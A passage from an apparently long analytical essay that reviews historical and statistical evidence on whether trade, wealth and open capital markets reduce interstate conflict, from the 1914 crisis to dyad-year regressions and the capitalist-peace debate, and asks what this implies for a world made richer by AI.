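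A government can choose how much trade to give up in a war based on how long it expects to fight. If it expects to win quickly, it can plan to lose very little trade, so the opportunity cost of war is smallest for the government most confident of a quick victory.

### What one war can show

Five crises among the connected powers (Siam, Fashoda, the North Sea fishing boats, and Morocco twice) ended peacefully before the crisis of July 1914 led to war. Suppose that without trade each such crisis had a 20% chance of becoming a war, and that trade cut this to 10%. Five peaceful settlements followed by a war would then have a probability of about 6.6% if trade had no effect and 5.9% if it halved the risk, so the record barely favours either view. If trade had instead cut the risk to 1%, as some of the optimists of 1913 believed, the same record would have a probability of less than 1%, about a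 seventh of what it would be if trade had no effect. The war is therefore strong evidence against the belief that trade had made a great war nearly impossible, but weak evidence on whether trade had made one less likely.

Gartzke and Lupu also argue that scholars who pick 1914 because a war happened cannot learn much about what prevents wars. Their comparison of east and west is a better design, but the two groups also differed in wealth, nationalism and what they were fighting over. Gartzke and Lupu cannot show that leaders in the west backed down for economic reasons. They admit this, and point out that leaders who avoid a fight to protect trade may give some other reason or leave no record.

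The case is more useful for showing how the restraint can fail, in part because of allies. Drexler's model, like a bargain between the United States and China, has two actors who both expect to share the growth. But in 1914 Austria-Hungary was an ally with less to lose from a broken European economy and, in its own view, more to lose from peace. Gartzke and Lupu (2014) concluded that the greatest danger now came from countries such as North Korea, which have little trade to protect but can draw in others that do. An ally that expected no share of the wealth from AI could draw its patron into a war in the same way, unless the patron was willing to let it lose.

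Moltke's fear of Russia is the closest parallel to worries about an AI race. Germany had become much richer over forty years of peace and could expect to keep growing, but Moltke, its chief of staff, still wanted to fight before 1917. More growth for both countries would not have reassured him, because he feared Russia's growth. A government that believes its rival is two or three years from a decisive lead in AI would be in a similar position, though AI capabilities are harder to measure than Russian divisions and railway lines were.

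Ties in 1914 were also deep but uneven. Russia did 45% of its trade with Germany, and six German-owned factories produced 80% of Russia's chemicals, according to Engelsberg Ideas. Such dependence gives the stronger side leverage, as French lenders had over Germany in 1911. AI creates similar dependence because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Whoever controls such a supply may win a dispute by threatening to cut it off, but the loser will then probably spend the next few years making sure the threat won't work again, as Germany did after Agadir.

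## Statistical studies of trade and conflict

The crises before 1914 are too few to show how much trade lowers the risk of war, so researchers have collected thousands of cases and looked for an average effect. World totals don't help much. The economist Mathias Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, compared two centuries of world trade with the frequency of militarized interstate disputes and found no simple pattern. Before 1914 trade grew, yet disputes were common. Between the world wars both fell. After 1945 trade grew quickly while disputes became rarer, but the trade boom after 1990 brought no clear further drop. World military spending has shrunk as a share of output since 1960 while trade has grown, which fits the commercial peace theory better, though the end of the Cold War could explain much of the decline in spending.

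### How a dyad-year study works

Researchers therefore compare pairs of states. They record whether a dispute began between each pair in each year, then run a regression to estimate how each factor changes the chance of a dispute when the others stay the same. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett did more than anyone to establish this design. They published a study of the years 1950 to 1985 in 1997, and extended the data back to 1885 two years later. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett 2001) covered nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, and a version written with Michael Berbaum appeared in 2003.

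Oneal and Russett measured trade by adding a country's exports to and imports from its partner and dividing by the country's GDP. This gives two figures for each pair, and they used the lower one, reasoning that the state with less to lose is freer to use force. If trade with B is worth 2% of A's GDP and trade with A is worth 0.4% of B's, the pair scores 0.4%.

Studies of trade and conflict need control variables because some factors affect both. Neighbours trade more than distant countries, and they also fight more, because they can dispute borders and their armies can reach each other. A study that ignored distance could easily make trade appear to cause war. Oneal and Russett controlled for distance, shared borders, alliances, the balance of military power and whether the pair included a great power. They also controlled for how democratic the less democratic state was and how many international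 organisations both states belonged to.

Because most disputes fall far short of war, Oneal and Russett ran the analysis twice, once for all disputes and once for those in which at least one soldier died.

### What Oneal and Russett found

Their example is a pair of minor powers that share a border, have no alliance and have not had a fatal dispute for seven years. If the two trade very little, the chance that a fatal dispute begins in a given year is 0.86%. If their trade is at the 90th percentile for neighbouring pairs, the chance is 0.58%, or 32% lower. For disputes of every kind, the reduction is 20%. Over fifty years, at constant rates, the chance of at least one fatal dispute would fall from about 35% to about 25%.

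Democracy and the balance of power have stronger effects than trade in these results. Moving from the least to the most democratic pairs cuts fatal disputes by 86%, and a very lopsided balance of power cuts them by 71%. The evidence for trade is also less secure. Most of Oneal and Russett's factors are statistically significant at the 0.1% level, but trade's effect on fatal disputes is significant only at the 3% level. A 1998 study by Nathaniel Beck and colleagues found that the effect of trade disappeared after controlling for how long each pair had been at peace. Oneal and Russett replied that this control hides part of the effect, because trade itself helps to produce the long peace.

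Even the heavy trade in the study was modest. At the ninetieth percentile of neighbouring pairs, trade was 1.25% of the less dependent state's GDP, whereas Germany's trade with Russia alone was about 5% of German national product in 1913. The study therefore mostly compares pairs that trade almost nothing with pairs that trade a little, and it offers little evidence about rivals that trade the most.

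Oneal and Russett also tested Copeland's claim that expectations about future trade matter more than present trade. They assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue. A pair of countries whose trade had been high for seven years had a 0.58% yearly chance of a fatal dispute. The chance was 0.61% if trade had risen to that level from nothing and 0.55% if it had fallen from twice that level. Copeland's theory predicts the opposite order. But the differences are tiny, and past trends are a crude measure of what leaders expect, as Copeland's account of Germany before 1914 suggests.

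### Barbieri and the choice of measure

Katherine Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, had reached almost the reverse conclusion. She found that low to moderate interdependence went with fewer militarized disputes, but extensive interdependence went with more, whether or not the two states depended on each other equally. Interdependence had no effect on wars. Her data covered 14,341 dyad-years from 1870 to 1938, including 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars, and she controlled for shared borders, democracy, relative power and alliances.

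Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured trade. Barbieri took the partner's share of each country's total trade and combined the two shares into a score that rises when they are large and when they are similar. On the 1913 figures given earlier, Germany and Russia score about 0.17 and Britain and Germany about 0.11, so by her measure the pair that went to war first was also the more interdependent.

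Trade share and trade relative to GDP can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Suppose country A's total trade equals 5% of its GDP and 40% of that trade is with one neighbour, so its trade with the neighbour is worth 2% of GDP. Country B's total trade equals its whole GDP and 8% of it is with the same neighbour, so that trade is worth 8% of GDP. A is five times as dependent on the neighbour as B by trade share, but a quarter as dependent by the GDP measure.

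The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Quan Li pointed out in 2003 that a partner's share of a country's trade equals the country's trade with that partner relative to GDP, divided by its total trade relative to GDP. A high share can therefore mean that the partner is important or that the country hardly trades with anyone else. Barbieri's finding may partly reflect the behaviour of closed economies.

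The commercial peace argument concerns what a state would lose by fighting, and the GDP measure is a closer estimate of that loss. But it too ignores how easily the state could find another supplier, so neither measure captures vulnerability in Baldwin's sense.

The studies also differ in how they treat distance. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, note that Barbieri did not control for it, although distance strongly reduces both trade and conflict. Her control for shared borders captures only part of its effect. Jackson and Nei report that when Oneal and Russett looked more carefully at proximity in 1999, they again found that trade reduced conflict.

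Barbieri's null result for wars is weak evidence either way, because her data included only 14 wars. Suppose half of her dyad-years had high interdependence, and this halved the risk of war. About five of the 14 wars would then fall in the high-interdependence half and nine in the other half. But if trade had no effect, five or fewer wars would still fall in the high-interdependence half about 21% of the time by chance.

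Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, reviewed the theory and evidence on trade and conflict. They found that recent formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict or, in one case, make it worse. Much of the statistical work, however, still reported a direct link between the two.

### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

As the Pig War showed, bad relations can themselves reduce trade. Countries on good terms would therefore trade more and fight less even if trade had no effect on peace. Political disputes can reduce trade substantially without any fighting. After France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq in 2002–03, trade between France and the United States fell by about 9%, according to a study that Thoenig reviews, even though neither government imposed sanctions. Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin (2025), in *Rivalries,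 War, and Trade*, found that trade from 1950 to 2019 was significantly lower between countries that saw each other as military threats, beyond any reduction caused by war.

To deal with this problem, Oneal and Russett used a test devised by the economist Clive Granger. They checked whether past trade helps to predict disputes after accounting for past disputes, and found that it does. They also tested whether disputes affect trade, and found that a fatal dispute cut trade by 33% in the following year and 26% in the year after that. They concluded that trade and peace promote each other.

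The test establishes which came first, but that doesn't always establish cause. If businesspeople see a quarrel developing, they may cut their trade three years before the first shots. Trade would then fall before the dispute without having caused it. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found mixed evidence of this. In their preferred estimate, trade was already below normal in each of the three years before a conflict, so they used trade from four years earlier when they tried to predict disputes.

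In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated two equations together, one for how conflict affects trade and one for how trade affects conflict. They found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau reached a similar conclusion in 2005. If these findings are right, the earlier studies were measuring the effect of peace on trade.

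Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade does promote peace*, reanalysed the data from two earlier studies. They used the gravity model, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. Large countries also have more disputes, and distant ones have fewer. One study had left distance out of its conflict equation, and the other had not controlled adequately for size or power. When Hegre and colleagues corrected this, they again found that trade reduced conflict.

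They also argued on logical grounds that if violence damages trade, it would be puzzling if trade did not make conflict less likely, since leaders who ignored the damage would be irrational. The argument is inconclusive because leaders could take the loss into account and still find it small compared with what they were fighting over. Or, as Morrow argued, the other side could respond to their reluctance to fight by demanding more.

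The statistical correction is more persuasive than the logical argument, but the exchange exposed a weakness in the method. To separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade, a researcher has to assume that some factor influences trade but has no direct influence on conflict. Results can change with the assumption, and few things that affect trade between two countries have no bearing on whether they fight.

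### Pairs that are not separate

Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao raised a different objection in 2007, that ordinary regression treats each pair of states as separate evidence even though the pairs overlap. A dataset records many pairs at war in 1914, but most of them would have stayed at peace that summer without Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia. When Ward and colleagues allowed for such connections, they found considerably weaker support than the usual studies had for the idea that trade, democracy and international organisations promote peace.

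*A mixed effects model for longitudinal relational and network data* (2010) shows how strongly observations of disputes between states depend on one another. States that start many disputes also tend to be the targets of many, with a correlation of about 0.56. Whether a state starts disputes this year depends heavily on whether it started any last year. The United States had far more disputes than its characteristics would predict, especially given its distance from the Middle East. Every pair that includes the United States shares this tendency, so a hundred such pairs provide much less information than a hundred independent observations.

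Oneal and Russett adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair of countries, but not for connections between different pairs. The true uncertainty is probably larger than they reported. This matters especially for their result on trade and fatal disputes, which was already near the edge of statistical significance.

### Air freight as a natural experiment

When two things influence each other, economists typically estimate the effect of the first on the second with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the first and has no other connection to the second. In studies of trade and conflict, it substitutes for assigning trade to pairs of countries at random.

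*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight between 1962 and 2014 to study trade and conflict. Air freight became much cheaper relative to sea freight, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two examples. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq by sea travel about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed little for them.

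Suppose that pairs of countries with roundabout sea routes and pairs with direct ones both start with a 1% chance of a dispute each year. After air freight becomes cheap, trade in the first group grows by half and its chance of a dispute falls to 0.8%, while both stay the same in the second group. If cheaper flights affected disputes only by increasing trade, the extra trade caused the drop of 0.2 percentage points. Friendly governments might also trade more, but friendship did not determine which sea routes were roundabout, so it should not distort the comparison.

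Feng and colleagues found that trade reduces both the probability and the intensity of conflict. According to a CSIS commentary on the paper, doubling trade between two countries cuts the probability of a militarized conflict by roughly 30%. Feng and colleagues found a similar result using the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia. Trade also made it less likely that two governments would regard each other as strategic rivals. Christopher Meissner co-wrote both the paper and the commentary, so the commentary is not an independent assessment.

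The method assumes that cheap flights affect peace only through trade. Aircraft also carry students, tourists, migrants and ministers, and if people who visit a country become less hostile to it, some of the effect attributed to trade is due to travel. The Soviet opening poses a further problem because the Cold War began to ease in the same years. Feng and colleagues report that their result holds up in tests for many such confounders, but no test can check for all of them.

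The estimate also applies to a particular kind of trade. Airlines carry goods that are valuable for their weight, such as electronics and machine parts, while grain and ore go by ship. If relations improve because factories trade components with each other, the 30% figure could be right for that trade and much too high for a country selling iron ore. CSIS reports that the effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, where China, South Korea and Thailand joined the same manufacturing networks. American alliances and China's economic reforms after 1978 also changed the region in those decades.

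Other researchers have used instrumental variables, with mixed results. In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Reshad Ahsan, Laura Panza and Yong Song used winds and tropical cyclones as instruments, since these affected sailing ships but were unrelated to European politics. They estimate that the growth of Atlantic trade from the mid-seventeenth to the early nineteenth century lowered the likelihood of a new conflict in Europe by about 14%, from a base of 2.3%. Part of the reason was that Atlantic trade raised wages and armies shrank, which is close to Rowe's account of how trade makes soldiers expensive.

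*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) used changes in the cost of sea and air transport, much as Feng and colleagues did, but tested whether trade brings governments into closer political alignment. It found no effect distinguishable from zero. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, since governments can avoid fighting without agreeing on anything. But the null result is harder to reconcile with the finding that trade makes governments less likely to see each other as rivals.

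CSIS uses the 30% estimate to argue that blanket efforts to reduce economic integration, such as the decoupling from China that some advocate, will on average make conflict more likely, and that governments have not taken this risk into account. It accepts that dependence can give a rival leverage and considers narrow measures to secure particular supplies defensible. If the effect worked equally in both directions, halving trade would raise the probability of conflict by about 43%. That is a big assumption, because Feng and colleagues studied trade that grew as freight became cheaper. When a government deliberately cuts trade, it also sends a signal that may provoke its rival more than the lost sales do.

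### Easier to replace, easier to fight

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig asked how trade with the rest of the world affects the risk of war between two countries. If a country buys all its machine parts from one neighbour, war with that neighbour would stop its factories. If it later buys equal amounts from ten countries, including the neighbour, the war would cut off only a tenth of its supply, which it could probably replace. The country then has less reason to avoid that war, even though its total trade has grown.

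Their study of the years 1950 to 2000 supports this. Trade between two countries lowered their risk of conflict, while their trade with other countries raised it. Both effects were strongest between neighbours, which have the most to dispute. They estimated that thirty years of globalisation, which increased both kinds of trade, had on balance raised the probability of conflict by around 20% for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. Such pairs had about a 5% chance of conflict in a given year. For distant countries the net effect was very small. Between 1950 and 2000, the average distance between countries in conflict halved.

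Their model also implies that globalisation makes wars involving the whole world less likely, because such wars would cut off the alternative suppliers too. This would be good news about great-power war, but they deduced it from the theory and did not test it.

Their evidence that trade between two countries lowers the risk of conflict is weaker than their evidence that openness to other countries raises it. When they compared each pair only with itself at other times, which removes every permanent difference between pairs, the first effect disappeared and the second remained. They attributed this to poor trade data for countries in conflict and turned to instrumental variables, where the first effect reappeared. The two instruments were the tariff preferences that rich countries give poor ones and a pair's remoteness, meaning how few alternative suppliers it has nearby.

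Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's analysis using their computer code. He found that the tariff variable, which should only be 0, 1 or 2, sometimes had values such as 5 or 8. After he corrected it, neither instrument predicted trade as it should, and he abandoned both. With newer data, from 1976 to 2014, he also failed to reproduce the effect of trade measured four years earlier, although trade measured in the same year gave the pattern they had reported. Same-year figures are the most open to the objection that conflict drives trade.

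There is also some tension with older work. Oneal and Russett cite a study by Hegre and Soo Yeon Kim which found that countries with more total trade relative to GDP took part in fewer conflicts. Perhaps open economies fight less overall but lose some of their restraint towards neighbours, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

Gowa and Hicks reached the same basic insight separately by studying wartime trade, so it doesn't depend on the contested estimates. Diversifying supplies therefore protects a country from a rival's pressure but also makes the rival easier to fight.

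### Trade between democracies and other governments

Ito was mainly interested in political systems. He reasoned that an elected government that goes to war with an important trading partner must answer to the firms, workers and consumers hurt by the war, while an authoritarian government has less to fear from them. He classified countries as democratic, authoritarian or hybrid (partly democratic) and compared each pair of countries with itself over time. He also controlled for anything that affected all of a country's relations in a given year, such as a revolution or a recession.

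The table shows the change in disputes per 100,000 dyad-years that his main estimates imply for a doubling of trade. His data contain roughly 440 disputes per 100,000 dyad-years.

| Type of pair | Change in disputes when trade doubles |
|---|---|
| Two democracies | −34 |
| Democracy and authoritarian state | −8 |
| Democracy and hybrid regime | −7 |
| Two hybrid regimes | +3 |
| Authoritarian state and hybrid regime | +9 |
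| Two authoritarian states | +9 |

The effect, which Ito calls small, is 34 fewer disputes in 100,000. Because disputes are rare, that is about 8% of the average rate. It is probably a larger fraction of the rate among democracies, which have fewer disputes. For pairs of authoritarian states, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The United States and China, like most of the pairs of countries that worry governments today, belong in the second row, where the effect is about a quarter as strong as between democracies. People invoke the commercial peace most often when discussing these rivalries. The result held when Ito excluded oil and gas, and a similar pattern appeared when he replaced trade with a measure of how intertwined two countries' supply chains were.

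Ito gave up on instrumental variables, so he could deal with reverse causation only by using trade from earlier years. Trade in the previous year was still associated with fewer disputes. But if democracies cut trade with a government they have come to distrust, and later clash with it, his method would attribute some of the earlier peace to trade. His explanation also goes beyond his evidence. He found that the link between trade and peace varies with the type of government, but he did not observe voters or firms restraining anyone.

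### Rare wars and average pairs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns disputes rather than wars. In Ito's table of 267,344 observations, hostilities reached the level of war in 90, or about one in 3,000. Oneal and Russett left out all but the first year of each world war because trade figures for the later years are fragmentary, so their data barely include the wars that most concern people who write about AI and great powers. Since 1945, great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale only in Korea. The finding that trade reduces fatal disputes more than minor ones gives some reason to expect it to restrain wars too, but that is an extrapolation.

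An average effect can also hide large differences between pairs of countries. Most pairs, like Bolivia and Mongolia, have nothing to fight about and would stay at peace without any trade. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig dealt with this by letting the effects vary with distance. But a 30% average reduction could mean that trade halves the risk for many pairs and does nothing for a few bitter rivals. A government facing such a rival would be wrong to apply the average to its own case.

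The size of the loss is also uncertain. According to Thoenig, Glick and Taylor estimated that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War by roughly a third. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that trade between enemies fell by more than 35% in the year of a conflict and took about 17 years to recover, while trade with other countries hardly changed. Their data include many clashes far short of war, but the survival of much of the trade fits the argument in the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* that states often keep trading with their enemies.

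Alliances and nuclear weapons are the hardest confounders to remove. The countries whose trade grew fastest after 1945 included Japan and the members of NATO, which were also under American nuclear protection and faced a common enemy. An earlier CSIS analysis estimated that NATO membership raises trade between members by 12–27% in the long run, so the alliance could have produced both the trade and the peace. Oneal and Russett controlled for alliances and were surprised to find that allies had more disputes than other states and traded less, other factors being equal. These results suggest that their alliance variable, which grouped NATO with neutrality pacts, did not capture what was special about NATO. They had no variable for nuclear weapons. Comparing a pair of countries with itself over time removes the effect of a nuclear arsenal that existed throughout the period, but not of one acquired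 during it.

Even a perfectly measured effect of trade would not apply directly to wealth from AI, because most of these studies divide trade by GDP. If AI multiplied the GDP of two countries by ten but only doubled the trade between them, their measured interdependence would fall by 80%, and Oneal and Russett's equations would predict more disputes. The equations do not include wealth as a separate factor, so they cannot be used to estimate whether being ten times richer would offset the fall in interdependence.

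## Studies of wealth, open markets and oil windfalls

The AI abundance argument is about wealth more than trade, so the most relevant studies compare states by how rich they are and how they earn their income. Political scientists who study the capitalist peace mostly agree that certain kinds of rich country rarely fight one another, but they disagree about whether wealth is the reason. Oil exporters belong in the comparison too, because some became rich within a few years while producing little besides oil. These are the closest historical examples of a sudden national windfall.

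### Rich neighbours and distant rivals

Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, argued that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests make military disputes less likely. His reasoning about development is close to Brooks's argument that a conqueror can hold land and minerals but struggles to use skills and finance. Soldiers are also expensive in a rich country, so it can usually buy what it wants for less than seizing it would cost.

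But richer states can also afford long-range aircraft and supply ships. Gartzke expected development to reduce disputes between neighbours, who often quarrel over territory, and to increase them between distant states, many of which are too poor to send forces that far.

He tested this on pairs of states between 1950 and 1992, although his data on financial openness began only in 1966. He measured development by GDP per head in the poorer of the two states, and let its effect differ between neighbours and other pairs. His measure of open markets was the less open state's score on an index of government restrictions on foreign exchange, payments and capital movements. He measured interests by how similarly the two governments voted in the United Nations General Assembly.

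Both halves of his prediction about development held. Open capital markets and similar voting were also associated with fewer disputes. Once he included these factors, the two states' level of democracy no longer made a significant difference, and he concluded that capitalism explained the peace that others had credited to democracy.

The split between neighbours and distant states is a problem for anyone who expects AI wealth to reduce conflict between the United States and China, which share no border. On Gartzke's estimates, growth would lower their risk of a dispute only through its effects on their markets and interests, and would otherwise raise it. The increase would probably be smaller than for a pair like Brazil and Nigeria, because the United States and China can already reach each other. More encouragingly, Kim (2013) found that states with more foreign direct investment and greater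 financial openness started fewer disputes, and that these economic effects were much stronger between neighbours and between major powers than in other pairs.

Gartzke's data also include no country nearly as rich as those AI optimists describe. The richest countries in his sample had perhaps fifty times the income per head of the poorest, but none was ten times richer than the United States. A relationship that holds for incomes between $500 and $25,000 may not hold at $1 million.

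### The middle of the climb

Gartzke's two effects pull in opposite directions. In *Violent Adolescence* (2005), the political scientists Charles Boehmer and David Sobek worked out what this might mean for a single country as its economy grows. The poorest states may want their neighbours' land but can do little to take it, while the richest can send forces almost anywhere but gain little from territory. States in the middle have both a reason to take land and the means to do so.

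For illustration, suppose a poor state scores 3 for wanting to fight and 1 for being able to, a middling state 2 and 2, and a rich state 1 and 3. Multiplying the two scores gives 3, 4 and 3, so the middling state is the most dangerous. Boehmer and Sobek found this pattern in data from 1870 to 1992, with involvement in disputes rising and then falling as states developed.

Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 fit the curve well. South Korea and Taiwan grew faster than either but do not fit it, though both relied on American protection and would have had little chance of winning a war they started. If the curve is right, growth in very poor countries could increase conflict before reducing it.

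Other work on poor countries does not fully agree with this. *Violent Adolescence* implies that disputes should increase early in development, but *Democratic vs. Capitalist Peace* (2014), which studied only pairs of developing countries, found that higher development was associated with fewer disputes and that democracy made no significant difference. This may be partly because *Violent Adolescence* followed single states while the later study compared pairs. A state could become more aggressive towards some countries as it developed while most pairs in its region had fewer disputes.

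Poverty also seems to weaken the other supposed causes of peace. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, by Michael Mousseau, Håvard Hegre and John Oneal, studied fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992. It found that two democracies were not significantly safer from each other if the poorer one had a GDP per head below $1,400. Trade that mattered to both economies had its own peaceful effect.

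### What happened to the claim about democracy

The rarity of war between democracies, which scholars call the democratic peace, is one of the most studied findings in international relations. Gartzke had been disputing it for some time. In a 2005 report he wrote that economic freedom was about fifty times as effective as democracy in reducing violent conflict. The ratio is that large mainly because his estimate for democracy was close to zero, and a modest correction to that estimate could cut the ratio from fifty to five.

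Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced Gartzke's result to three choices. The sample left out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, for which data on financial openness were missing. Many of the Cold War's worst rivalries were between a communist state and a democracy, so dropping them makes pairs that are not both democratic look more peaceful than they were. Gartzke also added controls for region. Democracies cluster in western Europe and North America, so a control for Europe can pick up part of democracy's effect. Dafoe also found that Gartzke had misspecified his controls for time, which account for how risk changes over the years. He concluded that the democratic peace remained one of the most robust findings in the field.

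A similar objection applies to Gartzke's use of UN votes. If democracy halved the risk of a dispute entirely by bringing governments' aims closer together, a regression that holds voting constant would show no effect of democracy. Controlling for open markets could hide an effect of democracy in the same way, if democracies tend to open their markets.

Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) took another approach in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole pattern. If pairs of democracies have one fifth as many disputes as other pairs, a factor that fully explains the gap must be at least five times as common among the democratic pairs. Imai and Lo found that it would have to be about 47 times as common. They checked known candidates decade by decade, and only financial openness in the 1980s met that threshold.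 It did so only when they counted disputes of all kinds and used Gartzke's own measure of democracy, and this is the only real support for his claim.

The association between open capital markets and peace has survived better than Gartzke's larger claim. In *Observing the capitalist peace*, Dafoe and Kelsey (2014) accept that countries with open capital markets tend to have fewer disputes and wars, although Dafoe had done as much as anyone to refute the larger claim. The AI argument depends on whether open markets and wealth contribute to peace, and why, but it doesn't require democracy to be irrelevant.

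### Do markets carry signals?

Gartzke's preferred explanation for the role of capital markets was that financial losses in a crisis signal resolve. Dafoe and Kelsey tested this on six crises, chosen by a formal procedure, in which the mechanism should have been at work and easy to see. They searched press reports, government documents and other sources to find out whether the relevant people had noticed the market losses and drawn conclusions about the other side's resolve.

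They concluded that signalling of this kind may operate in major conflicts but is unlikely to explain much of the link between open capital markets and peace. They studied only six cases, but had picked them to favour the theory, so the weak result is stronger evidence against it than it would be if the cases had been chosen at random.

Kim did find some support for signalling, though through trade rather than finance. He separated the decision to start a dispute from the target's decision to respond with a threat or force of its own. Targets were less likely to respond when the challenger depended more on trade with them. This fits the idea that targets take a threat more seriously when the challenger puts its own trade at risk by making it.

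If signalling explains little, something else about financially open countries must keep them out of fights. They tend to be rich, to trade a lot and to be allied with the United States. Their firms may lobby against disruption, or their governments may want fewer things that they could get by force. Each explanation would have different consequences if AI changed who owns capital and who depends on it, and the studies of openness alone are not enough to determine which is right.

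### Life insurance as a measure of capitalism

Mousseau offers the most developed alternative. He thinks the key factor is how ordinary people make a living. In what he calls a clientelist economy, they get jobs, loans and protection through a family, a party or a patron. In a contract-intensive economy, they deal mostly with strangers and rely on the courts to enforce agreements.

Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2013) argue in *Capitalism and Peace* that dependence on markets leads to peace. People who depend on a market do better when everyone else in it is prosperous, foreigners included, so they have no wish to see a foreign economy wrecked. In a clientelist economy, groups compete for a fixed amount of government money, so one group can gain only if another loses. Rulers there have reason to reward their supporters at others' expense, and may keep up a quarrel with a neighbour to hold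 a divided country together. Mousseau and colleagues reject the idea that small government produces this peace, pointing out that rich market economies all have governments that spend heavily to keep markets growing.

They measured contract intensity by the value of life insurance in force per person. A customer pays premiums for decades, but the insurer pays out only after he has died, when it can no longer lose his business by refusing. Life insurance therefore depends on courts more than almost any other purchase.

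Mousseau reported in *The Social Market Roots of Democratic Peace* (2009) that between 1961 and 2001 democracies had many fatal clashes with each other, including at least one war, but contract-intensive economies had none. The usual example of a war between democracies is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. By Mousseau's classification, countries had clientelist economies in more than half of all the years they spent as democracies.

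The 2013 chapter moved from militarized disputes to international crises. In a crisis, leaders believe that another state threatens something they value, that they have little time to respond and that fighting has become more likely. A crisis need not involve any use of force. Mousseau and colleagues ran their equations with and without the life-insurance measure. The table gives their estimates, and a negative number means fewer crises. Units differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

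| Factor (lower value in the pair) | Without life insurance | With life insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Trade relative to GDP | −1.14 | −0.44 |
| Openness to capital | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Energy use per head (their measure of wealth) | −0.05 | +0.62 |

Democracy, trade and openness all lost statistical significance when life insurance was added to the analysis. Wealth had no detectable effect on its own, but it was associated with more crises when life insurance was held constant. Most of the fairly wealthy countries with clientelist economies were communist states or oil exporters, such as the Soviet Union, Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

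The last row is the most interesting for AI. On these estimates, if both countries in a pair doubled their energy use per head and nothing else changed, crises between them would become about 54% more likely. If both doubled their life insurance per head instead, crises would become about 37% less likely. If they did both, the two effects would almost cancel. In these data, growth alone did not make crises less likely, and growth that left people dependent on patrons made them more likely.

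### How far to trust it

Dafoe and Russett (2013) replied to Mousseau in the same volume, in a chapter subtitled *The Evidence Still Says No*. They argued that a handful of regressions could easily produce his results even if democracy were a powerful cause of peace. He might have measured something badly, had too few crises to work with, or held constant something that democracy itself brings about. They cited hundreds of statistical studies, as well as historical case studies and survey experiments, as evidence against his view.

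They also objected that failing to detect an effect is different from showing that there is none, and the table supports them. Mousseau's estimate for democracy fell by half, to −0.05 per point on a scale from −10 to 10. That still implies about 63% fewer crises for pairs at the top of the scale than for pairs at the bottom, though the margin of error runs from about 90% fewer to about 75% more. The estimate for open capital markets is also uncertain. Each step on the index was still associated with about 8% fewer crises, with a margin of error from 16% fewer to 2% more.

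Another weakness of Mousseau's life-insurance data is that real figures existed for only 64 of the 157 countries, so at most about one pair in six had real figures for both countries. Mousseau and colleagues estimated the rest from consumption, investment, energy use and other information, including whether a country was communist and how much it depended on oil exports. The estimates closely match the real figures where both exist, with a correlation of 0.97. But because of these estimates, "contract-poor" will partly mean "communist or oil-exporting" in many pairs, and those countries may have had more crises for other reasons, such as the Cold War.

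Mousseau was right to complain about how others had treated missing data. More than half the crises between 1966 and 1992 (146 of 285) involved a country without a figure for capital openness. Gartzke dropped such cases in his 2007 paper. In a later paper with Joseph Hewitt, he scored the missing figures as zero, as if every country without data had closed its markets completely. By Mousseau's count, the zero was wrong for at least 2,432 observations.

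Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, in *The Democratic Peace*, re-examined several challenges and again found that democracies were unusually peaceful with one another. Mousseau (2019), in *Four Ways We Know the Democratic Peace Correlation Does Not Exist*, argued that the pattern vanishes once a study accounts for contract-intensive economies. Both sides accept that rich market democracies do not fight each other. Researchers may never be able to determine statistically which feature is responsible, because almost every contract-intensive country is also a democracy (Singapore is the one lasting exception). The two sides disagree mostly about poor democracies and rich autocracies. Rich autocracies matter most for AI, because a communist party governs one of the two leading countries.

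### Governments that do not need taxpayers

Patrick McDonald, whose study of tariffs before 1914 came up earlier, has examined how governments are funded. His *Peace through Trade or Free Trade?* (2004) found that low trade barriers reduced conflict and that the volume of trade alone was a poorer predictor of it. He argued that tariffs enrich protected industries, which then support the government that protects them, even when it is aggressive.

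*The Purse Strings of Peace* (2007) and a book two years later extend the idea to state property. A government that depends on taxes has to keep taxpayers content, and they will resist paying for a war they don't want. If the government owns railways, mines or factories, it has other income and more freedom to fight. Tsarist Russia, for instance, drew a large part of its revenue from state railways and a monopoly on vodka. McDonald found that states with a higher share of revenue from sources other than taxes were more likely to get into military conflicts.

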